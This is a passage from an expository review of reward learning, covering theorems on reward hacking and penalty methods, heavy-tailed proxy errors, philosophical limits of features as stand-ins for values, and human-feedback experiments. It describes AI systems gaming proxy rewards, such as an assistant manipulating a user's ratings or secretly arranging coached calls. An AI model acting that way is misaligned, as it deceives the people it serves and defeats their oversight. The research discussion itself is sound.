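| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
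| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising actions is the same as penalising situations and actions, so the methods in the RLHF row differ only in the penalty formula. The "true reward" in that row is a larger reward model, not human judgement. The results use the best penalty strength for each method. A developer who couldn't see the true reward would have to guess that strength, because the theorem's formula for it requires knowing the correlation.

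*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same threshold and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. It also proves, under its own assumptions, that the reward its method produces is not hackable in this sense. But beating the base policy is a modest standard. An assistant could meet it by finding Ana a flat slightly better than the tolerable one she already has.

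### Rare but enormous errors

A penalty on straying from the base model may fail if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare fast enough, loosening the penalty can raise true utility as high as you like. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the base model.

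Suppose the probability that a reward model overrates a reply by more than t points is 1/t³. Replies overrated by more than a million points then occur once in 10¹⁸ replies. If a new policy produces such replies one time in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 100, although 9,999 replies in 10,000 are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.003, so the usual penalty for the change is tiny. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 50 million.

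The χ² penalty works better in the heavy-tailed case. There, χ² would be about ten billion, and its square root, 100,000, is far more than the gain of 100. But Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee requires the proxy to have finite variance, which the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions lack.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. This is reassuring for the models they tested, but they note that heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere, so future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

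### How capable the optimiser has to be

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make an objective safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold between these two levels of performance, so on their account the danger comes from the agent's competence.

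By their theorem, a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's true preferences. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing a random objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the random objective's level, with an allowance for its variability, is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two given outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible.

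Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the agent couldn't reach the first. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare among those the agent might pursue, and nobody has measured how rare they are. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, whereas reward models are useful only because similar outcomes tend to have similar values. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value but still treats the groups as unrelated.

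The same paper proves that an agent that optimises only to a limited degree can outperform uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer supplies. Some objective and level of optimisation will achieve this, provided that some uninformed policies turn out better than others. One way to limit optimisation is a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one of the million railway settings caused a crash but the agent rated it as perfect, a maximiser would be certain to choose it, while a quantiliser would choose it about once in 10,000 tries. A quantiliser would offer much less protection if crashes made up most of the top 1 per cent.

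The failures in these theorems occur only if reward learning produces a bad proxy and policy training then finds a policy that exploits it. Most of the theorems assume the second step. Neth's conditions concern where optimisation ends up, however long it takes. Cross and colleagues let the optimiser's power grow without limit, and the agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* knows its environment and picks the best policy in it. Skalse and colleagues assume less about the optimiser but conclude only that a harmful change of policy exists.

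A real training run starts from one policy, changes it in small steps and stops when the budget runs out, so it may never come near a narrow peak in the reward function. Developers also usually freeze a system before they release it. Training then no longer pushes the system towards its objective, although it may have learned to act as if it were pursuing one. But stopping early gives little protection when the bad policy is easy to find, as it was for the boat that went round in circles.

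## Philosophical argument: can features stand in for the valued thing?

The theorem about omitted features assumes that the designer could have listed whatever is missing. Beauty, for example, was a quantity like happiness that the designer left out. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that any list of features, however long, could include everything people value. They argue mostly from examples, and one good example is enough to refute the claim that features always suffice. But we need measurements to learn how often features fail and how much harm follows.

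### Caring about what nobody observes

Ana wants her mother to be well. She can't observe this directly, so she infers it from phone calls and from how her mother climbs the stairs. In statistics, her mother's wellbeing is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but never observes. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that most of what people value consists of latent variables in their own models of the world, which may be wrong. An AI system has a different model. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to determine what a person's variables correspond to in the world or in the AI's model, if anything.

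We can't even tell from Ana's choices whether she cares about her mother being well or only about the signs of it in their calls. Suppose she values her mother being well at 10 and being unwell at 0. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her mother is well after a cheerful call and a 20 per cent chance after a gloomy one, so the expected values are 9 and 2. Someone who cared only about the calls, and valued cheerful ones at 9 and gloomy ones at 2, would make the same choices about when to ring or visit.

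Offering to coach the mother to sound cheerful would not tell these two people apart. Ana would refuse because she would learn nothing from a coached call, but a reward function that depends on what she does as well as on what she hears can also give a low value to any call that follows her agreeing to the coaching. In general, if we replace the value of a hidden state with its expected value given everything the person observes and does, her behaviour stays exactly the same. But an assistant that acted on the replacement could still have Ana's mother coached in secret.

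People also care about things their choices never affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that an AI system therefore has to predict most of a person's values from a limited sample.

*The Pointers Problem*, a commentary on Wentworth's post, identifies a difficulty that would remain even if a learner had extracted Ana's values exactly. The learner would still have to act on them in a world that it describes in different terms. In the commentary's example, people talk about depression as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system might model all those links in detail but have no variable for depression, while the people it works for want to be rid of depression but can't follow the detail. The system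 shouldn't aim to convince them that the depression has gone, and if it adopts their cruder model, it will treat them less well than it could. Wentworth suggested translating between the two models, but a good translation may not exist.

The commentary proposes that the system should use whatever model people believe tracks the things they care about. For example, a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is over her own, even though she doesn't share the psychiatrist's theory. She needs the psychiatrist's estimate to correlate with the truth rather than with her own estimate, because the psychiatrist could make the two estimates agree by fooling her. This standard is sensible, but it depends on people being good judges of whom to trust.

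Some concepts may correspond to nothing real. The commentary imagines a person who explains honesty, diligence and the rest of morality by the need to keep the ancestors' ghosts happy, and then learns that there are no ghosts. This person might keep the old rules without the explanation, abandon everything that the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which rules would have seemed worth keeping anyway. An assistant can't find out which response is right by measuring anything about ghosts, and the person may not trust their own first reaction.

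The essay *The AI is the model* goes further and concludes that we shouldn't expect to find a separate object called "human values" that we could hand to a planner. I can want to go to the gym only under a description of the world that contains people, gyms and going, so a system that represents my wish has to model much of my world too. In principle, the system could convert my wishes into a score for every possible history of the universe, but the full set of scores would be too big to build or use. This argument is mainly about practicality, and it has less force for a narrow task such as finding a flat.

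The best reply to the pointers problem is that a capable system may already have the human concept. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that language models learn from text how people use evaluative words, and so may approximate what many of those words mean. A current chatbot can explain why someone might want to live near her ageing mother without anyone having to define that wish in terms of map coordinates and bus timetables.

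But a system can have a concept without aiming at it, just as a swindler can know what honesty is without being honest. If developers train Ana's assistant to raise the rating she gives after each viewing, it may use its understanding of her attachment to her mother to write a more persuasive description of a flat an hour away. To aim the assistant at what Ana values, the developers need a training signal that rewards the valued thing itself, or a way to find the concept inside the system and connect it to what the system pursues. Researchers can test separately whether a particular system has a concept and what it does with it. The argument shows only that having the concept doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it.

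### One particular mother

Ana would not exchange her mother for a neighbor who is just as kind, tells the same sort of stories and makes better soup. Philosophers have discussed such cases in works about love, keepsakes and art. G. A. Cohen, Niko Kolodny, Christopher Grau, Erich Hatala Matthes and Hichem Naar do not discuss AI in the works described here, so applying their arguments to learned objectives goes beyond what they say.

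Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his academic career. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, quotes his remark that he would hate to lose it even if he could get another with the same off-round shape and dingy colour. Cohen valued the eraser for its relation to him. He thought people can also value something as the particular valuable thing it is, even if they have no connection with it. On this view, we have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when replacing them would produce more value. A standard optimiser does not account for this reason, so it will replace anything that scores 10 with something that scores 10.1.

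In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau describes a thought experiment in which a close friend is about to leave for a planet exactly like Earth. Her life will go as well there as it would have here, but you will never hear from her again. A perfect duplicate, created just before the switch, will take over her job and friendships. The duplicate has all her qualities, yet most people would feel that they had lost something. Readers who doubt this can imagine that they are the one being replaced and that their friend doesn't mind.

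Robert Nozick made the same observation about love, which he said does not transfer to someone else with the same characteristics, or even to someone who "scores" higher on them. He found this puzzling, and some philosophers have denied it. In Plato's *Symposium*, Diotima teaches that people love only the good, so anyone with as much good in them would do just as well. Pascal argued that a person can lose her beauty to smallpox, or lose her judgement and memory, and still be the same person, so someone who loves her for these qualities does not love her. But he thought nobody could love a soul without qualities, so he concluded that we never love anyone, only qualities. Grau replies that even if we ought to love only qualities, our reaction to the duplicate shows that we don't. A system meant to learn what people value has to learn what they actually love, regardless of what they ought to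 love.

The obvious reply is to add a feature to the listings for each flat's distance from Ana's mother, which the learner could then weight. Living beside the kind neighbour or a duplicate of her mother would then add no reward. Reward functions can include such a feature, so this reply refutes the claim that no reward function could represent Ana's attachment.

Being Ana's mother is a different sort of feature from rent or size. Any flat could have a garden, and a surveyor could see that it did. But the surveyor couldn't work out which of two women was Ana's mother from even the most detailed description of how they look and behave, because that depends on their history. In practice the assistant will rely on a name, a phone number or a face, and a duplicate could have all of these.

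Someone also has to choose the right relation, since "gave birth to her" picks out the wrong woman if Ana was adopted. Kolodny argued in 2003 that love consists in valuing a relationship, which suggests a feature such as "has a long and affectionate relationship with Ana". But if Ana had a second relationship of that kind, the feature would make the two interchangeable. Naar, in *The possibility of fitting love*, holds that relationship-based theories face worries about replaceability, as quality-based theories do. He proposes combining them, so that our reasons for loving someone are her qualities as they appear in her relationship with us. To exclude every substitute, the feature would have to specify this relationship with this woman, which would make it little more than a label for her.

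We can't solve the problem by giving every object a label, because most things are replaceable. Matthes points out that everything has a unique history, but if someone steals your umbrella, you want a replacement. On his definition, an object is meaningfully irreplaceable only if every substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. So we have to know how a thing is valuable before we can tell whether its history matters. Two Warhol prints from one series might be valuable in exactly the same way. You should then accept either in place of the other, although it would still be very bad to burn one. Matthes also argues that people can value a thing for its history even when it has a suitable replacement.

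Ana's choices are unlikely to show which of her possessions and relationships are replaceable, like an umbrella. Every flat near her mother has also been near a kind woman who tells good stories, so those two features have always had the same value, like the garden and the nearness in the earlier example. The assistant could separate them by offering her a substitute, as it reasonably might for an umbrella, but offering a substitute for her mother would be absurd.

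The reward function therefore survives this reply, but so does the philosophical point, because general properties are not enough and somebody has to say which individuals matter. Ana's assistant could find this out by asking one question and writing down an address. This would be much harder for a system that planned the redevelopment of a city, since almost every old tree or corner shop might matter to somebody in this way. Only a survey of the residents could show how often the system would go wrong.

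### The reasons behind a preference

Ana may want to live near her mother because her mother needs help with the shopping, or because they enjoy having lunch together. For now, both reasons lead to the same ranking of flats. If a neighbour takes over the shopping, only the second reason still applies. An assistant that has learned her ranking but not her reason has no basis for deciding whether to change its recommendations.

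Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call approaches "preferentist" if they treat preferences as the basis of alignment. These approaches model people as roughly maximising a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, and judge an AI system by how well it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preference is a thin concept, because it only ranks one option above another. Honesty, health and beauty are thick concepts, which both describe a thing and evaluate it, and people use thick concepts to construct their preferences.

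A designer could make each thick concept a feature and learn its weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this oversimplifies what the concepts mean. To judge whether an action was helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, you have to compare it with what the field already knows. A sensor could not read off helpfulness or novelty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in stages. The person first evaluates the options under each concept, then weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and then acts.

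Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that choices mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Some economists disregard choices made under conditions such as addiction, but they can't work out which conditions to disregard from preferences alone. Edelman and colleagues also criticise writing values down as plain text. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether a chatbot should answer a student's take-home exam, and people often write political slogans when they write down their values.

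Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They describe a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would attend to when choosing their words, and excludes criteria that are only a means to something else. This yields answers like kindness and support, whereas a simple poll might have collected "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

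Someone still has to decide what is merely a means and whether a slogan expresses a real conviction. A thick model is therefore a set of normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't do without such assumptions. The advantage of a thick model is that people can read its assumptions and dispute them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

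A thin measure can also change what people care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified, often numerical versions of them, and adopts those versions instead. For example, a man who takes up walking for his health may end up walking just to reach 10,000 steps. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar change in schools, where political pressure for higher test scores crowds out the aim of producing creative or well-rounded citizens.

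Value capture is a particular problem for a learner because it hides the learner's mistakes. Once Ana judges flats by the assistant's match score, her choices will fit the assistant's model better. A developer who measured only predictive accuracy would conclude that the assistant had learned her values. To detect value capture, researchers would need evidence of Ana's values from before she started using the assistant, or evidence gathered independently of it.

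In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Only 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

The sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because Smart and colleagues selected it from 576 papers that cited four influential ones, most of them about training AI systems on human preferences. The annotators also disagreed fairly often. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, 75 per cent on whether it defined values, and only 53 per cent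 on whether its account of values was thick or thin. The broad finding about preferences is therefore more reliable than the finding that 66 per cent of the papers had a thin account. Neither finding shows that researchers who define their terms build better systems.

### Can a utility function include the reasons?

Defenders of utility functions have a good answer to some of this. A utility function can reproduce any consistent ranking of a finite list of options by giving 1 to the worst option, 2 to the next and so on. If Ana's reasons affect her ranking, we can include the circumstances in the options, so that "near her mother, who needs help" and "near her mother, who doesn't" get separate numbers. A utility function can therefore represent every effect her reasons have on her choices, as long as her ranking is consistent.

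Such a function is hard to learn. If 20 yes-or-no circumstances might matter, each flat has about a million versions, and Ana has compared only a handful. As with the chess player, a learner that can assign the numbers freely could reward whatever she did, without predicting what she would do next. Someone who knows that Ana wants to help with the shopping can work out how she would value most of the million versions without asking her.

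Another reply is to learn the values explicitly. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the task in two. Their learner first works out what each named value means in a particular setting, from examples in which experts say which option serves that value better. It then observes a person's choices and infers how much weight the person gives to each value. In their example, a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability chooses between two routes:

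| Route | Efficiency (time cost) | Sustainability (fuel cost) | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value that matters more to him. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until we fix the units. If we measured time in units half as long, the time costs would double to −3.6 and −4.2. With the same weights, the totals would be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway, so the driver would take the city route.

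The method also assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone means roughly the same thing by them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may not, since fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The method in a related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns one shared meaning for each value and groups people who weight the values similarly. Both papers test their methods in simulated settings, so they do not show how well the methods would capture real people's values.

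In the driving example, "sustainability" is just fuel consumption, so a measured feature still stands in for a value. The explicit label makes the substitution easier to notice. Ana would object at once if her assistant told her it measured "closeness to family" by the number of gardens nearby. Experiments such as the Deep Value Benchmark can test whether a trained system follows a value or a feature that usually accompanies it, which philosophical argument can't settle.

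### Options that share no scale

Giving every option a number assumes that any two options are comparable. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses the case to explain incommensurability. Two options are incommensurable for someone who finds neither better but doesn't find them equally good either.

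The usual test of whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. If the student considered the two options exactly equal, a chance to contribute slightly more to the war would make him prefer to fight. If he still has no preference, the options were not equal. No single utility function can represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Matthes notes that being incommensurable is different from being irreplaceable, since the owner of an irreplaceable painting may still have good reason to sell it.

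Could a learner detect incommensurability from choices? Suppose Ana must choose between staying near her mother and taking a job abroad, and that we could observe the same choice many times. She picks each option half the time. We then improve the job by 0.1 points. If she had thought the options exactly equal and never made mistakes, she would now take the job every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would take it 52.5 per cent of the time. If one option is better for her but she is unsure which, and her estimate of the difference on any given day is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, she would take the job 51 per cent of the time. If the options are incommensurable and she picks arbitrarily, the figure might stay at 50 per cent.

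It would take about 10,000 choices to distinguish 51 from 50 per cent with reasonable confidence, but Ana will make this choice only once. Even with that many choices, a wider range of uncertainty would bring the two figures closer together. Wang concludes that choices alone can't clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. A questionnaire could include "incommensurable" as an answer, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell it apart from being unsure or indifferent. A minority of philosophers think hard choices are always cases of uncertainty, in which case there is no separate incommensurability to detect.

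Experiments can still help show whether people's preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that some people's are. The philosophical argument explains why a single score can't represent such preferences, but it doesn't establish how many of an assistant's decisions involve them.

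One response is to keep the objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse than another option on at least one objective and no better on the rest. The remaining options are called Pareto optimal. This removes some bad options but doesn't identify the hard choices. If the objectives are saving lives and enjoying cake, preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, but nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

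Wang suggests using several reward functions with slightly different weights, and acting only when they agree. Suppose the job abroad scores 5 for Ana's career and staying scores 5 for closeness to her mother. A career point is worth 1, and three reward functions value a point of closeness at 0.8, 1 and 1.2. Staying is then worth 4, 5 or 6, against 5 for the job, so the functions disagree. They still disagree after a small pay rise that makes the job worth 5.5, as the test requires, but all three favour the job if a larger rise makes it worth 6.5. Wang offers this as a conceptual proposal and has not built it.

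The scheme resembles an assistant that keeps every reward function compatible with Ana's choices and asks her when they disagree. One of the assistant's candidates is right, and further evidence could reveal which, whereas Wang treats all the weights as permissible. The disagreement alone doesn't show which case applies. An ensemble can therefore represent a hard choice only if its designer already knows which range of weights is permissible and hasn't just failed to find the single right weighting.

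The assistant also has to do something when the reward functions disagree. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. It argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the weighting, because when the system acts, it must apply some hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. This is right, but it is not always a serious objection. Wang finds it hard to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona and thinks picking arbitrarily would be entirely appropriate, but tossing a coin would be a poor way for Sartre's student to decide.

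A person can decide how to make a trade-off when there is time to ask them. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for deciding how far a donated organ should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organs at risk. The researchers plotted the trade-offs between deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance, and left the choice of policy to the people responsible for it. A self-driving car also has to trade one person's risk against another's, but there is no time to consult anyone in traffic, so its engineers have to choose the weights in advance.

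## Experiments with people who teach a machine

Every reward-learning method assumes something about what people have in mind when they demonstrate a task, correct a machine or compare two behaviours. Researchers can test these assumptions by watching people do these things. But to check whether the machine has learned the right objective, they also need to know what the participants want, so in most of the experiments below they gave the participants an objective.

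### What people compare in two clips

People often teach an agent by watching two short clips of its behaviour and picking the better one. The usual model assumes that they judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible course. When actions have certain outcomes,

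regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the agent could still earn from that point on. The probability of picking clip A over clip B is then σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose a delivery van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each move. It starts three moves away, so V is 47. In the first clip it moves two steps towards the destination, and in the second it moves two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will pick each of them half the time. But the van could still earn 49 from where the first clip ends, and only 45 from where the second ends. The regrets are therefore 47 − (−2 + 49) = 0 and 47 − (−2 + 45) = 4, and the regret model predicts that people will pick the first clip 98 per cent of the time. When outcomes are uncertain, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality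 of the decision, so buying a lottery ticket can count as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

They prove that if people judge by partial return, even unlimited comparisons can fail to reveal the best policy. This can happen when people never make errors, because their answers give only a ranking of the outcomes, and a ranking was not enough to settle whether Ana should take the coin toss between flats. It can also happen when each clip contains a single step, because the comparisons show what each step is worth but not how much the person discounts later steps.

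Noise in people's choices does not help in the remaining case, where a task can end sooner or later. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the totals of two clips of the same length equally, so the predicted choices don't change. But the van now gets a reward of 1 for each move instead of −1, so its best policy is to drive around forever. This does not conflict with Skalse and colleagues' finding that noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward, because their setup gives the learner the discount factor and allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

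Comparisons by regret avoid all three problems. An optimal clip has zero regret and any other clip has more, so unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the optimal clips, and therefore the optimal actions. They still don't determine the reward function, since potential shaping leaves regret unchanged. The proof also relies on the strong assumption that people can recognise the best course when they see it.

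To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given in dollars. The van gained 50 at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the cost of a move. After excluding people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent (as geometric means) for people's actual answers, so the regret model's predictions were modestly better.

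The choice of model affected the learned reward functions more when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the partial return model, but with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, and without them it led to worse driving than random moves.

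The assistant that booked flat viewings for ever fails in that way only if people judge a clip partly by where it leads, and the participants did so. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a third model, in which people judge a clip by its partial return plus their own estimate of what will follow, so their false beliefs also affect the comparison.

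A choice between two clips shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) infer this strength from clues such as response time, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is strong. With simulated response times, their method needed 61 to 83 per cent as much data to match the usual method, though real response times may be less informative.

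### Changing how people judge

If people don't judge clips as the model assumes, researchers can look for a better model or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate it, and gave others only a reworded question. The table compares each group with a control group.

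| Change | Target model | Participants (control) | Judgements closer to the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
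| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 (10) | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 (9) | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 (9) | Not significantly | Yes |

In practice, developers could not show people these figures, because calculating them requires the reward function the developers are trying to learn. They could train people instead, but training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic tired people out, and these participants did report more trouble concentrating. Training also had less room to help, because untrained people's preferences already fit the regret model better than trained people's preferences fit the partial return model.

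The easiest change is to reword the question. Instead of asking which path people preferred, the researchers asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The effects were small and sometimes unintended. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked 10 people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which was not the model the researchers were targeting.

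Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is plausible in the delivery game, because the reward function was a price list that the researchers had supplied. For the same reason, the experiment could not have detected a change in anyone's values.

Rewording the question seems to fix the problem. A person can truthfully say that winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing and that buying the ticket was a poor decision. The learning algorithm only needs a record of which question she answered, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer because each contains information the other lacks. Training people to add up rewards is more worrying because, outside a game, somebody would have to tell them which rewards to add, and the data would then record the trainer's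 values.

Even setting that worry aside, training people to fit a model doesn't help if the model's data leave the objective undetermined. In the third row of the table, participants learned to judge by partial return and their answers fitted the model better, but the learned reward was worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

The differences between these models matter mainly for agents that act over many steps, and largely disappear when people compare single replies from a chatbot.

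### Corrections that fit no known feature

The learner in the delivery game had a complete list of the features that mattered, but a household robot probably won't. Suppose its features include the distance to the table but not whether a cup is upright, and somebody pushes its arm to straighten the cup. A standard learner can only attribute the push to the features it has, so it changes the weight on the distance to the table.

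Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β, the person's reliability in the Boltzmann model, together with the feature weights. Most methods fix β in advance. If no set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the estimate of β is low. A robot can treat a low β as a sign that its features are inadequate, and learn little or nothing from the person's correction.

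Twelve people tested the idea by guiding a real robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When the researchers asked them to avoid the laptop, which the robot's features covered, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. When the researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the features did not cover, β was low for every set of weights.

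The method failed when the person stood in a different place. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. This is proxy substitution with real teachers, and the measure designed to detect a missing feature failed to do so. Other participants moved the cup straight past the laptop, so pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, but avoiding the laptop remained the most likely explanation.

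Ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot responds to a low β by asking the person to teach it the missing feature. To teach the robot about the laptop, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The method assumes that the feature grows steadily weaker along this path, called a feature trace, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 39 positions supplies 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the original push to work out the feature's weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that start with no features. People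 teach the features one at a time, then teach the combined reward.

The researchers first supplied expert traces on a real arm. Because of the pandemic, the 12 users worked in a simulator, where each gave 10 traces for each of three features: distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. The features learned from their traces were much closer in accuracy to those learned from expert traces than to random ones. Rewards built from the users' features were more accurate than those a neural network learned directly from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. All 12 users had technical backgrounds, and they taught features the researchers had described. Bobu and colleagues note that someone who wants a robot to make her feel comfortable might not know how to demonstrate comfort.

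Feature traces can be ambiguous too. Dragging an arm away from a laptop may also take it away from a cup beside the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the laptop instead of correcting the robot's path. In their test, no learner could tell from robot movements whether the laptop or the cup mattered, but one could after the laptop had moved. Such an edit is like Ana's mother moving to a part of town without gardens. The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so the result shows that such edits contain the missing information, but not that ordinary users would think to make them.

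### Asking about neglected features

A feature can be on the robot's list and still be missing from the lesson. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may forget about the laptop, and her demonstrations will then resemble those of someone who doesn't care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with the usual linear reward, R = w·φ, and a separate β for each feature:

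P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(path)).

Here βᵢ measures how much attention the person pays to feature i. As with a single β, we can learn only the product βᵢwᵢ from demonstrations, but now the ambiguity is separate for each feature. If the person pays no attention to a feature, any weight on it fits the demonstrations.

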